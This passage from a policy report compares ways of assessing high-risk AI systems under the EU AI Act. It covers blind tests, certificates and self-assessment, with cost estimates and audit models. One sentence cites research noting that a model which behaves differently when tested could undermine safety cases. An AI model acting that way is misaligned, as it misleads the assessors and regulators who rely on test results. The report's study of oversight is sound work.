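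| The rate will stay low | The same test for every update | Changes in the crowd or the banned list |

Writing the argument down shows where more evidence would help. Another 3,000 volunteers would add little if the main doubt was whether the club was using the tested version. The format also makes accumulating doubts harder to overlook. If the five claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77% (0.95⁵).

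Such percentages are usually guesses, and a developer with a product to sell has a reason to guess high and leave out awkward claims. An outside assessor should therefore look for ways each claim could be false instead of just checking that it has a document attached. Li and colleagues point out that AI developers' safety cases rest mainly on test results, so a model that behaves differently when tested could undermine several claims at once. The AI Act doesn't require a safety case, but the stadium company could include one in its technical documentation to show the notified body how it got from its test results to its conclusion.

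### Four kinds of evidence compared

A government blind test usually provides the best evidence of how well a particular version of a system performs a particular task. An Annex VII certificate covers much more, but the strength of its evidence on performance depends on which tests the notified body accepted or ran. A buyer who can get both should first check whether the version numbers match. The table assumes that the provider runs the toolkit itself and that the blind test resembles NIST's, with hidden data and published uncertainty.

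| Question | Toolkit report | Government blind test | Management-system certificate | Annex VII certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the system on sale? | Only the provider knows | The public body knows what it ran, but customers may get another version | Covers the organisation, not a version | Must identify the system, but planned updates may follow |
| Does the measure match the use? | The provider chooses the measure | Same measure for every entrant, which may not suit the buyer | Doesn't measure a product's performance | The assessor judges the provider's choice |
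| Is the sample large enough? | Depends on the provider's data | Often large, with stated uncertainty | Auditors sample records, not the system's errors | No legal minimum, but the assessor can demand more tests |
| Could the developer tune or repeat? | Yes, without limit | Difficult if the public body limits entries | The company can prepare its records for the audit | Yes for the provider's own tests, less easily for the assessor's |
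| Can others repeat it? | Yes, with the same model, data and settings | Only with access to the hidden data | Another auditor can review the records but may judge them differently | Another assessor could, with the same access |
| Could someone have altered the records? | Yes, the provider controls them | The provider can't change the public body's records | Yes, the company keeps the records that auditors read | Yes for the provider's records, unless an outsider holds fingerprints |
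| What does it leave out? | Anything the provider didn't select | Documentation, human oversight and local conditions | Whether a particular product works well | Faults that nobody tested for, and problems that appear only in use |

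## What does each approach cost, and can they be combined?

A company that uses an outside assessor pays a fee, pays its own staff to prepare for the assessment, and earns nothing from the system while it waits. In public debate, people often lump these costs together with the cost of meeting the legal requirements, which a company has to bear even if it assesses its own system.

### What an outside assessment costs

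BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for Annex VII assessments, which BSI drew up while still seeking designation as a notified body. An applicant with up to ten sites pays €6,535 up front and gets nothing back if the application fails. The audit of the quality management system costs €2,390 a day. The review of the technical documentation, and possibly the data and model, costs €4,356 a day and takes at least three days.

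BSI sets the number of days separately for each client, so the totals below use assumed day counts. The highest count matches the 40 person-days in the earlier staffing estimate.

| Assessment | Audit days | Review days | Fee | Fee for a small company (15% discount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3 | €24,383 | €20,726 |
| Medium | 5 | 10 | €62,045 | €52,738 |
| Long | 10 | 30 | €161,115 | €136,948 |

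After issuing the certificate, BSI charges at least €2,720 a year to manage it, plus the cost of further audits. With two audit days a year, the medium assessment would cost about €92,000 over the certificate's four years, before any discount.

Assessing changes to a system can cost more than the original assessment. If each monthly update to the stadium system needed three days of review and a reissued certificate, the company would pay almost €170,000 a year. It therefore has a strong financial reason to plan updates in advance, so that the first assessment covers them.

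Staff time would add another €19,200 if the company's employees spent 60 working days preparing files and answering questions, at €40 an hour. Delay could easily be the largest cost. A company that expected its system to make a profit of €20,000 a month would forgo €240,000 during a 12-month wait, almost four times the medium fee.

### What internal control costs

The provider of the hiring tool does not pay an assessor, but it needs the same kind of documentation and quality management system as the stadium company. The research institute CEPS led a study of these costs for the Commission before the AI Act existed. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Over four years, the total is five to seven times BSI's fees for the medium assessment. A company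 that already has such a system would pay much less.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew on these estimates to report that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected that the think tank had apparently applied the 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting that error alone would cut the total to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

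The think tank's author, Ben Mueller, said his figure accounted for quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff had left them out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of medical device makers, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool could well have to build one.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still relies on the Commission's early estimates. These put the total cost of compliance for providers of high-risk systems at no more than €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards are available. Without those standards, the estimates are 34% higher, an increase of €68 million to €204 million a year.

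The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary commitment to prepare for the Act, and it is probably too low. Of the respondents, 60% gave a range for the increase they expected, and 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a range, the average was about 57%, using the middle of each range and 80% for the highest range. Both averages are based on expectations, and companies won't know their actual costs until they have to comply.

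The Commission originally estimated that documenting a system and providing information about it would cost about €8,000. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a statement on behalf of AI start-ups, says preparing a high-risk system for compliance can cost tens of thousands of euros. The statement gives no breakdown, so the two figures may cover different work.

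### What a free toolkit costs

Taxpayers pay to develop and maintain a free toolkit. If ten public employees maintained it, it would cost €600,000 a year, based on the €60,000 per post that the European Commission assumes for national authorities. If 1,000 companies used it, that would be €600 per company each year. Developing new methods costs more. The UK government has set aside £11 million for a fund that supports new assurance tools, mainly for highly capable AI.

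Running the tests is fairly cheap for a user. Many tests in Singapore's assurance pilot took 50 to 100 hours, which would cost €2,000 to €4,000 at €40 an hour. Specialist firms did that work, and a company without their experience would need longer. Computing usually added little to the cost.

Test data can cost far more than testing software. The hiring tool's provider might need three recruiters to judge each of 4,000 applications to measure accurately how well the tool finds suitable applicants. At five minutes per judgment, the work would take 1,000 hours and cost €40,000. A thousand providers doing this separately would spend €40 million, much of it on similar data. Governments could therefore save companies more money by sharing test data than by giving away software.

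### The case for more outside assessment

Testing companies are among the strongest supporters of outside assessment, and they would earn money from it. The TÜV Association represents the TÜV testing organisations. Its position paper *Strengthening market surveillance* (2026), which covers products in general, argues that outside assessment stops unsafe products before they reach customers, while market surveillance begins only once they are on sale. It also points out that companies pay to have their products assessed, which relieves the state and lets authorities concentrate on suspicious products.

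TÜV Rheinland lobbies openly on the AI Act amendment. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), describes this work as representing the viewpoint of independent assessment bodies.

Some supporters of independent assessment would not earn fees from it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, calls for independent audits of high-risk systems in its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation*. It thinks heavy reliance on providers' own assessments may weaken democratic oversight and the protection of fundamental rights. In April 2026, 32 civil society groups, including consumer organisations and doctors, opposed a plan to move medical devices, toys and other products out of the AI Act's direct reach. They were defending the Act's existing protections, which is a narrower aim than requiring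 outside assessment of every hiring tool.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory outside testing of frontier models, the most capable general models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal does not cover high-risk uses such as hiring.

Some evidence suggests that outside assessors find faults before products are sold. According to AESIA, notified bodies for medical devices often reject applications until the manufacturer corrects the problems. But TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at PIP, and Gujarat's auditors reported compliance at plants that broke the limits. Requiring more assessments would achieve little if assessors had the same incentives as those auditors.

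The argument about public money is only partly right. Authorities still have to approve and supervise the assessors, and companies will pass some of the fees on to customers, who include public bodies.

TÜV AUSTRIA's *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024) says that companies find the cost and duration of its audits acceptable, even for complex models. This is weak evidence, since TÜV AUSTRIA sells the audits. Its argument against "paper audits" for high-risk systems is more convincing, because an assessor who reads only documents can miss a badly designed test.

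### The case against

The companies that would pay for outside assessment make most of the arguments against it. The *Q&A* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, argues that a system that creates more work for certifiers is "not inherently safer; it is just more costly". This is correct but incomplete. The benefit of outside assessment depends on how many serious faults assessors find that providers would have missed or hidden, and nobody has yet measured this for AI.

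Makers of industrial robots and AI medical devices face overlapping requirements and need to find an assessor approved under both the AI Act and existing product law. DIGITALEUROPE is less convincing when it says they must put the same product through two separate assessments. Later in the same document, it acknowledges that the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing product assessment, and Team-NB describes a single integrated procedure for medical devices.

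That need could cause long delays. DIGITALEUROPE cites a Team-NB figure that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to seek designation under the AI Act. Extending outside assessment to hiring and credit at the same time would lengthen the queue for everyone. The risk of delay is a strong reason to phase in any extension, but a weaker reason never to make one, because more bodies may apply once they see demand.

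Companies also need time to apply new standards. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts this time at 12 months or more after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. The stadium company may have only eight months to apply the cybersecurity standard.

Fixed costs favour large companies. BSI's discounted medium fee is about 5% of annual revenue for a small company with €1 million in sales, while the full fee is about 0.06% for a company with €100 million. A wealthy company can also pay €10,925 a day for a "dedicated" review, which makes the schedule more predictable.

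Supporters and opponents of outside assessment have both proposed lower fees. The German consumer federation vzbv wanted them for small and medium-sized providers, and the European AI Forum wants them along with EU-funded vouchers. Vouchers covering half the discounted medium fee for 500 small companies would cost about €13 million, but they would not shorten the wait or pay for the companies' own preparation.

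The European AI Forum and the German AI Association (2026), another start-up group, also want a presumption of conformity for systems that successfully complete a regulatory sandbox. This would reward companies for taking part, but an authority that had spent months advising a company would then have to judge the result of its own advice.

The start-up groups disagree with the larger technology companies on some points. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move all remaining product laws to Section B of Annex I, so that AI requirements would come through each sector's own rules. The German AI Association opposed this because a small company selling in several sectors would have to learn different rules for each. Testing companies also opposed it and warned that sector laws would take five to ten years to catch up. Legislators moved only machinery, so it will soon be clear whether the Commission can supply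 the missing rules by August 2028.

Opponents are right that a certificate can quickly become outdated, since a provider may replace a model within weeks of a notified body examining it. In a strategy paper, the testing industry's international association proposes continuous monitoring, remote checks and simulations (TIC Council, 2026). These could help with a system that changes every month, but the paper doesn't show that they work for AI. They would also give the assessor a steady income from each client, which could make it more reluctant to withdraw a certificate.

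### Self-assessment with strong inspection after sale

Governments could instead let companies assess their own systems and inspect more of them after sale. This is cheaper for companies and avoids the wait for an independent assessment. But it works only if authorities know which systems are on sale, can get hold of the version in use, have staff who can test it, and act on what they find. They also need complaints from the people affected, who often don't know that AI was used to judge them.

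Public inspection has a poor record so far. The TÜV Association says market surveillance authorities are severely short of money and staff. It cites Commission figures showing that almost 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, and that authorities checked only 82 of every million products. The association has an interest in making public inspection look weak, but the figures are official. However, they concern imported goods, and AI inspectors would have far fewer systems to check.

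New York's experience is more relevant because it concerns hiring tools. The city's department found one breach where the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. Many EU member states were late even to name their authorities.

Staffing plans have also been modest. The European Commission estimated that supervising systems built on general-purpose models would take 55 posts if the work were centralised at the AI Office. It assumed that national authorities would otherwise need 117 posts across the EU, with only one in some countries.

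Stronger inspection need not cost much. The European Commission estimates that up to 7,425 companies may have potentially high-risk systems to register. Inspecting 5% of them each year, at 15 days each, would take about 28 full-time inspectors across the EU. At the Commission's staff costs of €30 an hour, this would cost €1.7 million a year, but that rate is unlikely to attract many machine-learning specialists. At BSI's rate for document reviews, the same inspections would cost about €24 million a year.

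Even the higher figure is less than €3,300 a year for each of the 7,425 companies. By comparison, a medium outside assessment for every company would cost about €460 million in total. The TÜV Association suggests that companies could help pay for the most expensive enforcement work.

Inspection costs less but also provides less protection. Inspectors who check 5% of companies a year will not reach most of them for many years, and by the time they find a biased hiring tool, it may have rejected thousands of people. Inspection therefore works better for harms that authorities can detect and correct quickly than for harms that are hidden or permanent.

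### Four combinations compared

Policymakers can also combine outside assessment, public testing and self-assessment. Suppose companies sell 1,000 high-risk systems, and 100 of them have a serious fault that the provider missed or hid. Also assume that an outside assessment costs the medium fee, takes 15 days and finds the fault in 80% of the faulty systems it covers. Only the prices and staff costs in the table come from BSI and the Commission.

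| Approach | Cost in the first year | Full-time staff | Faulty systems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of every system, for comparison | €62 million | 75 | 80 |
| Outside assessment that uses toolkit results | €49 million | 60 | 80, if the assessor checks the data |
| Outside assessment of the riskiest 10% | €6 million | 8 | 8 to 32 |
| Random audits of 10% after sale | €6 million | 8 | 8 |
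| Public blind tests and private audits of the organisation | €20 million | 35 | 64 |

**Toolkit results as input to an audit.** This row assumes that good test results save the assessor three of its ten review days, or €13,068 per system. The saving is plausible because, according to BSI's price list, the length of a review depends partly on how complete and well prepared the documentation is. Singapore's AI Verify already includes outside testers among its intended users. An assessor that accepts the company's figures without checking the test data will save more time but find fewer faults, so it should at least rerun a sample of the tests on its own data.

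Another option is to require outside assessment only above a risk threshold, as the AI Act does by requiring notified bodies only for some systems. The result depends almost entirely on where legislators set the threshold. If the riskiest 10% of systems include 10 of the 100 faulty ones, assessors find 8. If they include 40, assessors find 32 for the same money. Jacobs and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the current threshold for products. A better one would consider how many people a system affects and whether they can undo the harm.

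**Random audits of self-assessed systems.** Gujarat's repeat checks, which covered a random 20% of readings, are a precedent. Random audits find no more faults per euro than assessing everyone, but they deter companies from cutting corners. With a 10% chance of an audit each year, a provider with a serious fault has about a 28% chance of being caught within four years. If it saved €100,000 by skipping proper bias tests, the fine it expected if caught would have to exceed about €350,000 to make skipping them unprofitable.

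For small companies, the AI Act caps fines for such breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €150,000, and authorities would have to rely on their power to take the system off the market. Audits may also make customers less watchful. In Burnat and Davidson's model, stronger audits lead vendors to reduce harm, but customers then monitor less, which cancels out part of the gain.

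Random audits also show how often self-assessment fails. If auditors found serious faults in 8 of 100 randomly chosen systems, the share of all systems with serious faults that auditors could detect would probably be between 3% and 13%. The Commission has to consider how well internal control works before it extends outside assessment to hiring or credit, but it has no estimate of this failure rate. Inspections after complaints can't provide one, because they concentrate on systems that someone already suspects.

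**Public blind tests with private audits of the organisation.** NIST already runs blind tests of specific versions of face recognition software, and private certifiers audit companies' practices against ISO/IEC 42001. In the table, we assume that 60 of the 100 faults show up as wrong results, that blind tests find 90% of those, and that audits find a quarter of the rest. We also include €1 million for hidden test data covering 25 uses.

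This combination needs fewer private assessors, but it could miss faults in a system's documentation or in the way people oversee it. It also has no legal status under the AI Act, so the stadium company would still need a notified body if standards were missing. The company could enter NIST's test and get its management system certified now, then give both results to the notified body. The certificate might shorten the audit, since BSI considers existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when it decides how many days an audit will take.
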